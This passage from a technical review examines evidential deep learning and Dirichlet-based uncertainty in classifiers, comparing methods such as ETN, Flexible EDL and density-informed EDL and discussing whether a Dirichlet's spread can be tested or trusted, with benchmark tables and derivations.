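A more useful baseline is a single scale factor for all inputs, fitted with an EDL loss. On ImageNet, this ranked right and wrong predictions by confidence slightly better than ETN did. But its AUPR was about 17% lower than ETN's when ranking them by Dirichlet strength, and 21.5% lower when using mutual information to detect unfamiliar images. ETN therefore makes the Dirichlet's spread more useful, but the ImageNet results don't show that it improves confidence over a single scale factor.

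Chun and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, on two sets of multiple-choice questions, RACE (reading comprehension) and OBQA (elementary science). They trained the model with cross-entropy on each training set, then adapted every method on the validation set. One competing method was IB-EDL, which applies the information bottleneck, the principle that a network should keep only the information about its input that helps predict the label. The last layer in IB-EDL outputs a mean and a variance for each class.

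| Method | RACE accuracy | AUPR by confidence | AUPR by strength | OBQA accuracy | AUPR by confidence | AUPR by strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax | 89.5% | 97.1% | – | 87.1% | 96.9% | – |
| Dropout, 20 passes | 89.7% | 96.9% | – | 86.4% | 97.2% | – |
| IB-EDL | 86.0% | 96.2% | 92.7% | 81.6% | 94.3% | 83.1% |
| ETN | 89.7% | 97.6% | 96.0% | 88.8% | 97.2% | 94.6% |

ETN matches softmax or does slightly better, and IB-EDL does worse than both. Adapting on a small validation set may not suit IB-EDL, which changes the model's weights, so these results don't show how it would perform in ordinary fine-tuning. Its original results for unfamiliar questions also need caution, because McNamara found mismatched class counts. For both evidential methods, confidence ranks errors better than strength does. AUPR measures only ranking, so these results leave open whether ETN's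 probabilities are better calibrated than those of temperature-scaled softmax.

### Using density to set the strength

Carlotti and colleagues get the strength from a separate estimate of how common an input is. They train an ordinary classifier to give class probabilities $p_k(x)$ and fit a density to the training inputs or their features. With $n$ training examples and a flat prior,

$$\alpha_k = 1 + n \times \text{density}(x) \times p_k(x)$$

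The product estimates how many training examples of class $k$ lie near the input. Charpentier and colleagues' posterior network estimates the same quantity with one density per class, whereas this method needs only one overall. Their CIFAR-10 results include two methods that need several passes.

| Method | Passes | Accuracy | Brier score | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
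| EDL | one | 75.4% | 0.352 | 0.752 | 0.759 |
| R-EDL | one | 89.6% | 0.174 | 0.874 | 0.848 |
| Density-informed | one | 95.0% | 0.098 | 0.966 | 0.900 |
| Dropout | several | 95.3% | 0.073 | 0.880 | 0.883 |
| Deep ensemble | several | 96.1% | 0.059 | 0.963 | 0.907 |

The density-informed method performs much better than the other single-pass methods, though the comparison may not be even. The density-informed method uses a large network, WideResNet-28-10, while the EDL variants' accuracies of about 89% are close to those published for the smaller VGG-16. It has lower accuracy and a worse Brier score than the ensemble, and detects unfamiliar images roughly as well.

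In an experiment that removed one component at a time, the Brier score on CIFAR-10 improved from 0.098 to 0.083 without the density. The density alone had an AUROC of 0.969 for house numbers and 0.900 for CIFAR-100, at least as good as the complete method. An ordinary classifier with a separate density score would therefore have matched or beaten the complete method on both Brier score and AUROC. Combining the two in one Dirichlet is convenient and pulls the probabilities towards uniform for unfamiliar inputs, but it makes predictions somewhat worse on familiar ones.

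*GEM-FI* (Mohammed, Daneshfar and Liò, 2026) also combines density with evidence, using several evidential heads and a learned gate. On CIFAR-10, it reached 93.8% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.068, compared with 91.1% and 0.143 for DAEDL, an earlier density-based method. Unlike its baselines, GEM-FI was trained with synthetic outliers, which may account for part of its gain on unfamiliar images.

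### A more flexible distribution

A Dirichlet can't describe a network that hesitates between "almost certainly a 7" and "almost certainly a 9" while ruling out anything in between without also favouring near-certainty in other digits. Flexible EDL replaces it with a mixture of K Dirichlets. The network outputs α as before, plus a weight $w_k$ for each class and a positive number $\tau$. The component for class $k$ adds $\tau$ to that class's concentration parameter, and the mean prediction becomes

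$$\hat p_k = \frac{\alpha_k + \tau w_k}{S + \tau}$$

Flexible EDL's weights come from a softmax, so its mean blends a Dirichlet prediction with a softmax prediction. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy was 69.4%, against 45.9% for plain EDL and 65.9% for dropout. On CIFAR-10, it nearly tied with DAEDL in accuracy (91.2% and 91.1%) and in AUPR for errors (99.10% and 99.08%), but it detected house numbers better, with an AUPR of 91.2% against 85.5%. The extra outputs made it only 1.3% slower than EDL.

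The experiment on Dirty-MNIST, which mixes ordinary digits with ambiguous ones, includes a plain softmax baseline. Softmax had an accuracy of 83.9% and an AUPR for errors of 96.0%. Flexible EDL was barely ahead, at 84.3% and 96.2%, and plain EDL was behind, at 77.4% and 95.2%. Two of the three other EDL variants also had lower accuracy than softmax, and all three had a lower AUPR. Much of flexible EDL's clear improvement over plain EDL therefore only brings it level with softmax.

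### Fitting a Dirichlet to an ensemble

It is also possible to obtain a Dirichlet without any evidential training. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki train an ensemble of softmax networks and treat their predictions for an input as samples from an unknown Dirichlet. They then choose the parameters so that the Dirichlet's mean and variance match those of the samples, an approach called the method of moments. If the predictions for class $k$ have mean $m_k$ and variance $v_k$, rearranging the variance formula gives

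$$S = \frac{m_k (1 - m_k)}{v_k} - 1, \qquad \alpha_k = m_k S$$

Suppose five networks give the first of two classes the probabilities 0.90, 0.80, 0.95, 0.70 and 0.85. The mean is 0.84 and the variance 0.0074, so the strength is about 17 and α is about (14.4, 2.7). If the networks agreed more closely, the strength would be higher. Real ensembles don't follow a Dirichlet exactly, so with three or more classes, each class usually gives a different strength, and the method has to combine these strengths into one.

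Matching the mean leaves the ensemble's probabilities unchanged, so the ECE, log loss and predictive entropy are the same as for the ensemble. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki also try refining the parameters by maximum likelihood, which can change the mean. The fitted strength summarizes how much the networks disagree, so it will be high if they all make the same mistake. These Dirichlets are as accurate as ensembles, which probably explains their higher coverage on skin lesions, but they lack EDL's main practical advantage, which is needing only a single pass.

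### Shifted inputs

A blurred photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so reliability diagrams, log loss and risk–coverage curves still work on shifted inputs if they are labelled. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019), the main historical reference, compared softmax, temperature scaling, dropout, ensembles and other methods under increasing shift. Calibration worsened for all of them as the shift grew. Temperature scaling helped on ordinary test data but fell behind under larger shifts, and ensembles were the most robust overall. The study did not include Dirichlet-based classifiers.

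Song and colleagues found the same weakness of temperature scaling in EDL networks. They took their ten full EDL networks from the smaller ultrasound collection and tested them on 648 breast images from the larger one. Less than 0.5% of the predictions were for another organ, but the networks distinguished benign from malignant with only 60% accuracy. Applying the temperatures fitted to the original images raised ECE slightly, from 0.183 to 0.194. They didn't test the softmax networks on these images, so we can't tell from this result which loss handles the shift better.

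Some experiments test whether a classifier can tell shifted inputs from ordinary ones, which is different from testing its calibration. A slightly blurred photo of a cat may be easy to classify correctly, and a useful uncertainty score shouldn't flag it merely because it is blurred.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Calibration is undefined for unfamiliar inputs, because no class is correct and the predicted probabilities have no frequency to match. Detecting these inputs therefore needs a separate test. Carlotti and colleagues also report a Brier score against a uniform target for unfamiliar inputs. On CIFAR-10, plain EDL has the best score but is the worst at detecting unfamiliar images. A model can do well on this score, as on the cumulative entropy curve, by outputting a flat Dirichlet for every input.

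AUPR depends on the proportions of the two sets. In the same experiments, a version with no useful information about unfamiliarity had an AUROC of 0.501 for house numbers, which is chance, but an AUPR of 0.722. This AUPR is high because Carlotti and colleagues count the unfamiliar images as positives, and these outnumber the familiar ones. Flexible EDL's evaluation uses the familiar images as positives, where chance would be about 0.28, so the two papers' AUPR values for the same pair of datasets can't be compared, but their AUROC values can.

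Several experiments compare plain EDL directly with softmax. Scores in the ultrasound rows come from the maximum softmax probability, and scores in the other rows come from each method's own uncertainty.

| Familiar set | Set to detect | Measure | Softmax | EDL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller ultrasound collection | fetal ultrasound | AUROC | 0.936 | 0.961 |
| Larger ultrasound collection | lung ultrasound | AUROC | 0.933 | 0.930 |
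| CIFAR-10 | mildest corruptions | AUPR | 0.564 | 0.548 |
| CIFAR-10 | strongest corruptions | AUPR | 0.750 | 0.702 |
| Dirty-MNIST | pictures of clothing | AUPR | 0.981 | 0.922 |

EDL does better than the alternative in one comparison, equally well in one and worse in three. Its better result on fetal images is credible, since the two simple networks share their architecture and Song and colleagues used ten seeds. They had decided to reject a model as a replacement for the full EDL network if the 90% interval for the difference in AUROC included a loss of 0.03. The simple softmax network failed this test on fetal images, with an interval from −0.043 to −0.004. On lung images it passed by only 0.0005, although its average AUROC there was higher than the full EDL network's. Whether a model passes therefore depends heavily on how much its results vary between seeds.

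Newer variants do better than plain EDL. Flexible EDL outperforms softmax on all three non-ultrasound tests in the table, with AUPRs of 0.590, 0.787 and 0.998. ETN outperforms its competitors on many tests, though the supplement to *Evidential Transformation Network* shows a smaller lead under AUROC than under AUPR. ODIN, an older detection method for softmax networks, does slightly better than ETN on CIFAR-10 (0.873 against 0.865).

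A Dirichlet classifier's confidence often detects unfamiliar inputs better than the spread of its Dirichlet does. Chun and colleagues tested ETN on seven pairs of datasets, using confidence and two measures of spread, mutual information and differential entropy, as detection scores. Confidence was best on five pairs. On drawn versions of the ImageNet classes, for example, its AUPR was 74.9%, compared with 68.0% for mutual information. Differential entropy was best on the other two, by less than half a point. Anyone who reports a gain from the spread should therefore also report the result for the same model's confidence.

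### Attacked inputs

An attacker changes an input slightly to mislead the network. The true class stays the same, so error rates and calibration are still defined, but the attacker can target the uncertainty estimate as well as the prediction. Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues tested several families of Dirichlet-based classifiers against such attacks in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2021). Under attack, the uncertainty estimates no longer reliably distinguished correct predictions from wrong ones, attacked inputs from ordinary ones, or familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

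More recent results from Pandey and colleagues are more encouraging, since vacuity rose during their attacks if the evidence penalty was strong enough. But their attacks were designed only to raise the loss. An attacker who knows that a system rejects inputs with high vacuity would look for a change that produces a wrong answer and keeps vacuity low. Neither the ultrasound audit nor the speech experiments included attacks, so we can't tell from them whether EDL or softmax is safer against such an attacker. A fair test would use the same limit on pixel changes for both classifiers and aim each attack at the score that the system uses to reject inputs.

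## Testing whether the spread of the Dirichlet distribution can be trusted

Vacuity may rank errors well and still be too large or too small. Anyone who uses its actual value, for example to decide whether a kind of input needs more training data, relies on the width of the Dirichlet being right. No test that uses ordinary labels, including ranking tests, checks this width.

### Why one label per input is not enough

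Two forecasts for a coin can differ in spread but imply the same 50% chance of heads on a single toss. In one, the probability of heads is exactly 0.5. The other is the flat Beta distribution, the two-class case of the flat Dirichlet, in which every probability of heads from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Tossing a thousand such coins once each doesn't show which forecast is right, because about 500 heads will come up whether all the coins are fair or their biases are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

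The same is true of every Dirichlet, since the probabilities it implies for a single label are its mean prediction. If each input has only one label, two Dirichlets with the same mean give the same probability to any set of labels, so no metric computed from those labels can show which width is correct. Statisticians call the width unidentifiable from such data.

A second toss of each coin changes the situation. Two tosses of a fair coin agree half the time. If the biases are spread evenly, the chance of agreement is the average of $p^2 + (1-p)^2$ over all $p$, which is two thirds. For any Dirichlet, the chance that two independent labels for the same input agree is

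$$\sum_k \hat p_k^2 + \frac{1 - \sum_k \hat p_k^2}{S+1}$$

The second term is the total variance of the class probabilities, so it can be measured from pairs of labels. The table shows how many pairs are needed for the difference from a fixed probability of 0.5 to reach two standard errors.

| Output | Chance of agreement | Pairs needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | 0.667 | 36 |
| (10, 10) | 0.524 | about 1,800 |
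| (100, 100) | 0.502 | about 160,000 |

Pairs can easily show that a Dirichlet is much too wide or much too narrow, but they are nearly useless for checking whether a strength of 200 should have been 2,000.

### Higher-order calibration

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) builds a theory of calibration on this idea. Its example is a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a bone needs a cast. Suppose the model gives a probability of 50% for a large group of scans. Every scan may be ambiguous, or half may clearly show a bone that needs a cast and half one that doesn't, with the model unable to tell them apart. With one label per scan, the labels split evenly in both cases. If two doctors label each scan, they disagree half the time in the first case and never in the second.

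A classifier is higher-order calibrated if, among all inputs that receive the same predicted distribution, the true class probabilities follow that distribution. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that both parts of the usual split of uncertainty then equal properties of the true class probabilities among those inputs. The expected entropy equals the average entropy of those probabilities. The mutual information equals the average KL divergence of those probabilities from their mean, so it measures how much the true class probabilities vary among inputs that the classifier treats alike.

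"Epistemic" has a particular sense here. A classifier that can't distinguish the two kinds of X-ray could be higher-order calibrated and output high epistemic uncertainty. More training scans would lower that uncertainty only if the classifier learned from them to distinguish the two kinds.

Nobody observes the true class probabilities, so Ahdritz and colleagues define a weaker property that can be tested with $k$ labels per input. The predicted distribution of $k$-label sets must match the observed one. With $k = 1$ this is ordinary calibration, and as $k$ grows it approaches higher-order calibration. With two classes, the remaining error is at most $1/\sqrt{k}$, on a distance scale that runs up to 2. This bound is loose for $k = 2$, but two labels per input are enough for a Dirichlet, because they determine the mean and variance of the true probabilities in a group, and a Dirichlet's mean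 and variance fix its strength.

*The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) studies this case for two-class predictors that output only a mean and a variance. Its estimation rates apply to a perturbed version of the predictor.

A simple version of the test for a Dirichlet-based classifier is to compute the chance of agreement for each input from the formula above, bin the inputs by predicted mean and strength, and compare the average predicted agreement in each bin with the observed agreement. For example, if the outputs in a bin are all close to (2, 2), the predicted agreement is about 0.60. If the observed agreement is 0.75, the Dirichlets are too narrow, because that agreement at this mean corresponds to a strength of 1 rather than 4.

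Standard EDL couldn't correct this error. It adds one to the evidence for each class, so its widest output with two classes and an even mean is (1, 1), which implies agreement of two thirds. Agreement is 100% for the X-rays that divide into clear cases of both kinds, so even this output, which is meant to signal total ignorance, is too narrow.

The test needs more data when there are more classes. By Ahdritz and colleagues' bound, about 1,000 label pairs per group are enough for two classes, and about 8,200 for ten, to estimate the distribution of pairs to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. They suggest getting repeated labels from several experts or, when a small model is trained to imitate a large one, from the large model. The test can't be used for a patient's health outcome, which happens only once and so has no second label. The labels also have to be independent. If two radiologists learned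 the same mistaken rule, they will agree too often, and a Dirichlet of the right width will look too narrow.

### What minimizing a loss can elicit

EDL trains on single labels, so the same gap raises the question of where its strength comes from. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) examined this in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, using repeated tosses of one coin. They required that the distribution minimizing a loss become less uncertain, on average, as the tosses accumulate, and that it shrink to the coin's true probability with unlimited tosses.

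A loss averaged over the Dirichlet, without a penalty, fails the first requirement. For a convex loss such as the squared error, the average over a spread of probabilities is never lower than the loss at their mean, so the learner can always minimize the average loss by putting all its weight on one probability. After seven heads in ten tosses, it would predict a 0.7 probability of heads with complete certainty, just as it would after 70,000 heads in 100,000 tosses.

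Adding a KL penalty that pulls the distribution towards the flat one prevents this, but EDL applies the penalty to every training example, so it grows as fast as the data and never loses its influence. In ordinary Bayesian updating, the prior counts only once and the data eventually outweigh it. Bengs and colleagues concluded that a large penalty weight leaves the distribution too wide even with unlimited data, and that a small one makes the learner certain from the start.

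Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) report in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that the proofs by Bengs and colleagues contain an error. The proofs take the differential entropy of a distribution concentrated on one point to be zero, but it is minus infinity. Once this is corrected, the result about small weights fails, because any positive weight makes the loss infinite at complete certainty. The result about large weights now holds for every positive weight, and the result for losses without a penalty is unaffected.

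The simulation in the 2022 paper is also a poor guide to EDL. Bengs and colleagues report the entropy of the loss-minimizing distribution, which ranges from 0 when all the mass is on a single probability to 9.97 when the distribution is flat. For a fair coin and a penalty weight of 10, the entropy fell from 8.19 after 1,000 tosses to 6.53 after 10,000 and 4.87 after 100,000. An ordinary Bayesian posterior narrows at the same rate, which suggests that the simulation counted the penalty once for the whole sample. EDL applies the penalty to every toss, which at this weight would have kept the distribution almost flat however many tosses there were, so the published figures make the problem look milder than the argument implies.

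A better loss might still exist, and Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, argue that it doesn't. They extend the idea of a proper scoring rule to distributions over class probabilities. Suppose a learner's honest belief is the distribution $Q$, with mean $\bar p$, but it may report any distribution $\hat Q$. By its own lights, its expected loss is

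$$\mathbb{E}_{p \sim Q}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[L(\hat Q, y)\big] = \sum_k \bar p_k \, L(\hat Q, k)$$

Only the mean of $Q$ appears on the right-hand side. Two beliefs with the same mean and different widths therefore have the same expected loss for every possible report, so no loss can make the true belief the unique best report in both cases. This means that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for single labels.

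Bengs and colleagues state a stronger theorem, that no such loss is even proper if it meets either of two conditions. One condition, that the loss is lower exactly when the report gives the observed class a higher mean probability, seems too broad. With two classes, the Brier score of the mean prediction meets this condition but is proper, since no report has a lower expected loss than the honest one. (It isn't strictly proper, because every report with the same mean gets the same score.) The objection to EDL depends only on the weaker result.

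That result depends on having one label per input. With two labels per input, a loss can reward the right spread. Ahdritz and colleagues train on sets of labels by treating each possible set as a class and applying an ordinary proper loss. The table gives the log loss for ordered pairs of labels.

| True probabilities in the group | Loss of (1, 1) | Loss of (100, 100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 0.5 | 1.445 | 1.386 |
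| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 1.330 | 1.385 |

The narrow distribution scores better when every input is ambiguous, and the wide one scores better when the true probabilities vary. With only one label per input, the log loss would be 0.693 for all four combinations.

### A strength fixed by a training setting

Shen and colleagues work out what the training losses produce in place of an honest width. They show that the losses of several methods, including posterior networks and the reverse-KL version of prior networks, all fit the predicted distribution to a fixed target. For a penalty weight $w$, a flat prior and true class probabilities $\eta_k$, a network that fits perfectly outputs

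$$\alpha_k = 1 + \frac{\eta_k}{w}$$

The number of training examples doesn't appear. For an input whose labels split 70:30 between two classes, the best outputs with unlimited data are as follows.

| Penalty weight | Best output | Confidence | Vacuity | Standard deviation of $p_1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1.7, 1.3) | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | (8, 4) | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 0.01 | (71, 31) | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

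With unlimited data, nothing remains to be learned about this input, so the standard deviation should be zero. Instead, the designer's choice of $w$ determines it. The expected entropy, which many papers report as aleatoric uncertainty, also changes with $w$, although the labels are equally random in every row.

The formula gives a strength of $K + 1/w$ at the optimum for every input from the training distribution, so all these inputs have the same vacuity and can't be ranked by it. If vacuity still ranks errors on a real test set, that is because the network hasn't reached this optimum.

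The formula doesn't describe the original EDL exactly. Shen and colleagues prove that the squared-error loss also has a fixed target, though not one with a simple formula. But they apply the penalty to the full $\alpha$, whereas Sensoy and colleagues leave out the evidence for the true class. With the original penalty at full weight, the best output for the 70:30 split in the earlier example was (1.5, 1). That output also depends on the weight and not on the amount of data, but the strength can differ between inputs.

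To see whether trained networks behave this way, Shen and colleagues trained EDL classifiers on samples of increasing size. Test accuracy rose with sample size, but the average mutual information stayed almost constant. They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with penalty weights from 0.0001 to 0.1 and measured how well they detected images from four other sources. Smaller weights always improved detection. At 0.0001 the target strength for ten classes is 10,010, against 10 for an output with no evidence, so the network learns to give familiar inputs a very large strength. Shen and colleagues compare this with energy-based detectors, which are classifiers trained so that the sum of the exponentiated logits is large on familiar inputs and small on unfamiliar ones. They consider EDL a detector of this kind, in which the Dirichlet adds convenience but no statistical meaning.

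### Comparing the spread with repeated training

Anyone who criticizes the spread of a Dirichlet produced by evidential deep learning (EDL) should be able to say what the correct spread would be. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) propose a reference obtained by repeatedly drawing a new training set of the same size, training an ordinary classifier on it, and recording its prediction for a given input. The spread of these predictions shows how much the prediction depends on which examples happened to be in the training set, and the spread of the Dirichlet should match it.

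The procedure needs an unlimited supply of training sets, so Jürgens and colleagues used simulated data. Each training input was a number $x$ between 0 and 0.5, and its label was 1 with probability $0.5 + 0.4 \sin 2\pi x$. They trained small networks on 100, 500 or 1,000 examples and built the reference from 100 training sets. They compared it with the Beta distributions that EDL networks of the same design predicted for inputs from 0 to 1. The upper half of this range contained no training data.

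Without a penalty, the averaged loss gave Beta distributions that were almost single points, as the theory predicts. The parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. An entropy penalty with a weight of 0.01 widened the distributions, but they still differed clearly from the reference, especially where there were no data. Jürgens and colleagues trained 40 networks with the plug-in loss, which leaves the strength undetermined, on the same 1,000 examples from different starting weights. The estimated parameters varied widely between networks. Penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.5 all left the distributions relatively far from the reference.

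Their explanation is that the penalty fixes the total uncertainty the network may report over the training data, regardless of how much uncertainty the data justify. The accompanying theorem is rather weak because it shows only that the Dirichlet differs from the reference for some penalty weight and some input.

Tuning the penalty weight can't solve the problem in general. After $N$ tosses of a coin, the estimated probability of heads has a variance of $p(1-p)/N$. A Dirichlet has about the same variance if its strength is about $N$, and under Shen and colleagues' formula, a penalty weight of about $1/N$ would give that strength. But a classifier has many examples near some inputs and few near others, so each input would need its own weight. Bengs and colleagues had considered a weight that shrinks as the dataset grows, but objected that the designer would then be controlling the uncertainty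 from outside.

Matching the reference wouldn't prove that the spread can be trusted either. In a 2026 position paper discussed by Hoarau, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman argue that current methods of estimating epistemic uncertainty are fundamentally incomplete. They split a classifier's error into variance, which is the spread of predictions over training sets and random seeds, and bias, which is the distance between the average prediction and the truth. Repeated training reveals only the variance. Suppose the true probability is 0.9, but the network is too simple and its retrained versions cluster around 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The expected squared error is 0.0904, of which only 0.0004 is variance. A Dirichlet that matched this reference perfectly would be very narrow and far from the truth. Jürgens and colleagues say that their reference shouldn't necessarily count as the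 true epistemic uncertainty.

### Ranking without a scale

Jürgens and colleagues criticise EDL but accept that many tasks, such as detecting unfamiliar inputs, need only relative scores. They think this probably explains EDL's good results on those tasks. For example, if vacuity is higher for wrong predictions than for right ones, a user can set a rejection threshold on labelled data without assuming that a vacuity of 0.2 means anything on its own.

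This defence applies only to rankings that someone has tested. The fixed-target result predicts no useful differences in vacuity between familiar inputs for the losses it covers. With the original penalty, the differences partly reflect confusion between classes. A good ranking also doesn't show that the score measures lack of knowledge. If vacuity is high for pairs of classes that are easily confused, it may rank errors well, but collecting more examples of those classes might not reduce the errors.

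Shen and colleagues offer a more ambitious reply, which is to give the Dirichlet a meaningful target. They train several ordinary classifiers on random subsets of the data and then train one network to output a Dirichlet that fits their predictions. The negative result about scoring rules doesn't apply, because the network learns from whole sets of class probabilities and not from single labels. (Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that the result has limited reach in general, but ordinary EDL does learn from single labels, so for EDL the result stands.)

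In tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, networks trained this way generally detected both errors and unfamiliar images better than the usual EDL methods, with the clearest advantage on CIFAR-100. The networks' epistemic uncertainty also fell as the training set grew. Prediction still takes one pass, but training requires the collection of classifiers, and the method cannot detect any bias they share.

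### Epistemic calibration error

Hoarau proposes a test that appears to need only one label per input. It applies to two-class problems and to any model that predicts a distribution over the probability of the positive class. Consider all inputs that receive the same predicted distribution. Let $\Delta$ be its mean and $V$ its variance, let $\phi$ be a probability drawn from it, and let $r$ be the true frequency of positives among these inputs. The model is epistemically calibrated if the expected squared error of the drawn probabilities equals the variance that the model reports:

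$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r - \phi)^2\big] = V$$

This looks like a check of the spread against real errors. Writing $r - \phi$ as $(r - \Delta) + (\Delta - \phi)$ and expanding the square gives three terms. The cross term averages to zero because $\Delta$ is the mean of $\phi$, and the last term is $V$ by definition, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r - \phi)^2\big] - V = (r - \Delta)^2$$

The variance cancels, leaving the squared difference between the true frequency and the mean prediction. Hoarau uses the same algebra to prove that the two definitions of epistemic calibration are equivalent. Comparing two predictions that differ a hundredfold in strength shows how this cancellation affects the test.

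| True frequency | Prediction | Reported variance | Expected squared error | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | Beta(9, 1) | 0.0082 | 0.0082 | 0 |
| 0.9 | Beta(900, 100) | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| 0.8 | Beta(9, 1) | 0.0082 | 0.0182 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | Beta(900, 100) | 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 0.01 |

Both predictions pass when the frequency is 0.9, and both fail by the same amount when it is 0.8, so the criterion can't show which width is right. The coin example implies the same limit for any test with single labels.

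It tests whether the mean is calibrated within groups of predictions that share the same full distribution. This is stricter than ordinary calibration, which pools all predictions with the same mean. In the earlier example, every prediction had a confidence of 0.7, but accuracy differed with vacuity. ECE was zero, even though each vacuity group had a squared gap of 0.04 between confidence and accuracy.

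Hoarau proves that if a model is epistemically calibrated, the spread of its Dirichlet distribution carries no information about the label beyond what the mean provides. If a model passes this test, its variance therefore can't be better than its confidence for finding errors.

To estimate the error, Hoarau joins the ensemble members' predictions for each input into one vector and clusters these vectors into bins. For each bin, the estimator averages, over members, the squared difference between the observed frequency and the member's average prediction. The bin's error is the absolute difference between this result and the average reported variance. The expected epistemic calibration error (EECE) is the weighted average of these errors over bins.

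In wide bins, the variance no longer cancels. Suppose a bin contains two kinds of input in equal numbers. One member of a two-member ensemble predicts 0.8 for the first kind and 1.0 for the second, and the other member does the reverse. Each input has a mean of 0.9 and a variance of 0.01, and 90% of each kind are positive, so the model is perfectly calibrated. But each member averages 0.9 over the bin, so the squared gaps are zero, and subtracting the variance leaves an EECE of 0.01. Hoarau proves that the estimator converges to the true value as the data and the ensemble grow and the bins shrink, but a hundred clusters of long vectors may be far from that limit.

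Some published results seem to show this effect. Hoarau turned MNIST and CIFAR-10 into ten two-class tasks each and compared six Bayesian or ensemble methods, plus three others for illustration. One of these three, a likelihood-based method, had an accuracy of 99% to 100% on the MNIST tasks, an ordinary calibration error of 0.01 and an EECE of 0.14. The true squared gap can't exceed the mean squared error of the predictions. If the probabilities sampled for the test average to the method's own prediction, these figures limit that error to about 0.05, so most of the 0.14 would be uncancelled variance. Individual trees in a random forest disagree a great deal, so the same effect may also contribute to random forests having the worst average EECE of the six main methods on CIFAR-10.

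Dropout and a related method, DropConnect, did well on CIFAR-10. None of the models was an EDL classifier, so the experiments don't show how one would score. EECE squares the gap, so its values look smaller than ordinary calibration errors. An EECE of 0.01 corresponds to a gap of 0.1 if the gap is the same everywhere.

A Dirichlet-based classifier doesn't need the clustering. With two classes, its mean and strength determine the whole predicted distribution, so one can bin predictions by both and compare the observed frequency with the mean in each bin. This measures the same property in units that are easier to read and extends the earlier plot of observed and implied error rates within bins of vacuity.

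### Testing sets of probabilities

Some methods report a set of plausible class probabilities instead of a distribution over them. With two classes, the set might be an interval from 0.6 to 0.8 for the probability of the first class. A Dirichlet can also provide such a set, for example the region that contains 95% of its probability mass. Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025) developed a statistical test for these predictions in *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations*. The test checks whether some weighted average of the set's members is calibrated. The weights can differ between inputs, since different members of an ensemble may be reliable for different inputs.

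The test works with single labels because it checks a weaker condition. If a model gives the interval from 0.6 to 0.8 to a large group of inputs and 90% of them are positive, no weighted average can be calibrated, and the set is wrong. But an interval from 0 to 1 would pass whatever the labels were. A failure can therefore show that the reported sets are too narrow or in the wrong place, but a pass doesn't show that they are as narrow as they should be or that each input's true probability lies in its set. For example, a group with a frequency of 0.7 may consist of inputs whose true probabilities are all 0 or 1. Ahdritz and colleagues derive sets that contain the true class probabilities for a chosen share of the inputs in each group, but this again requires several labels per input.
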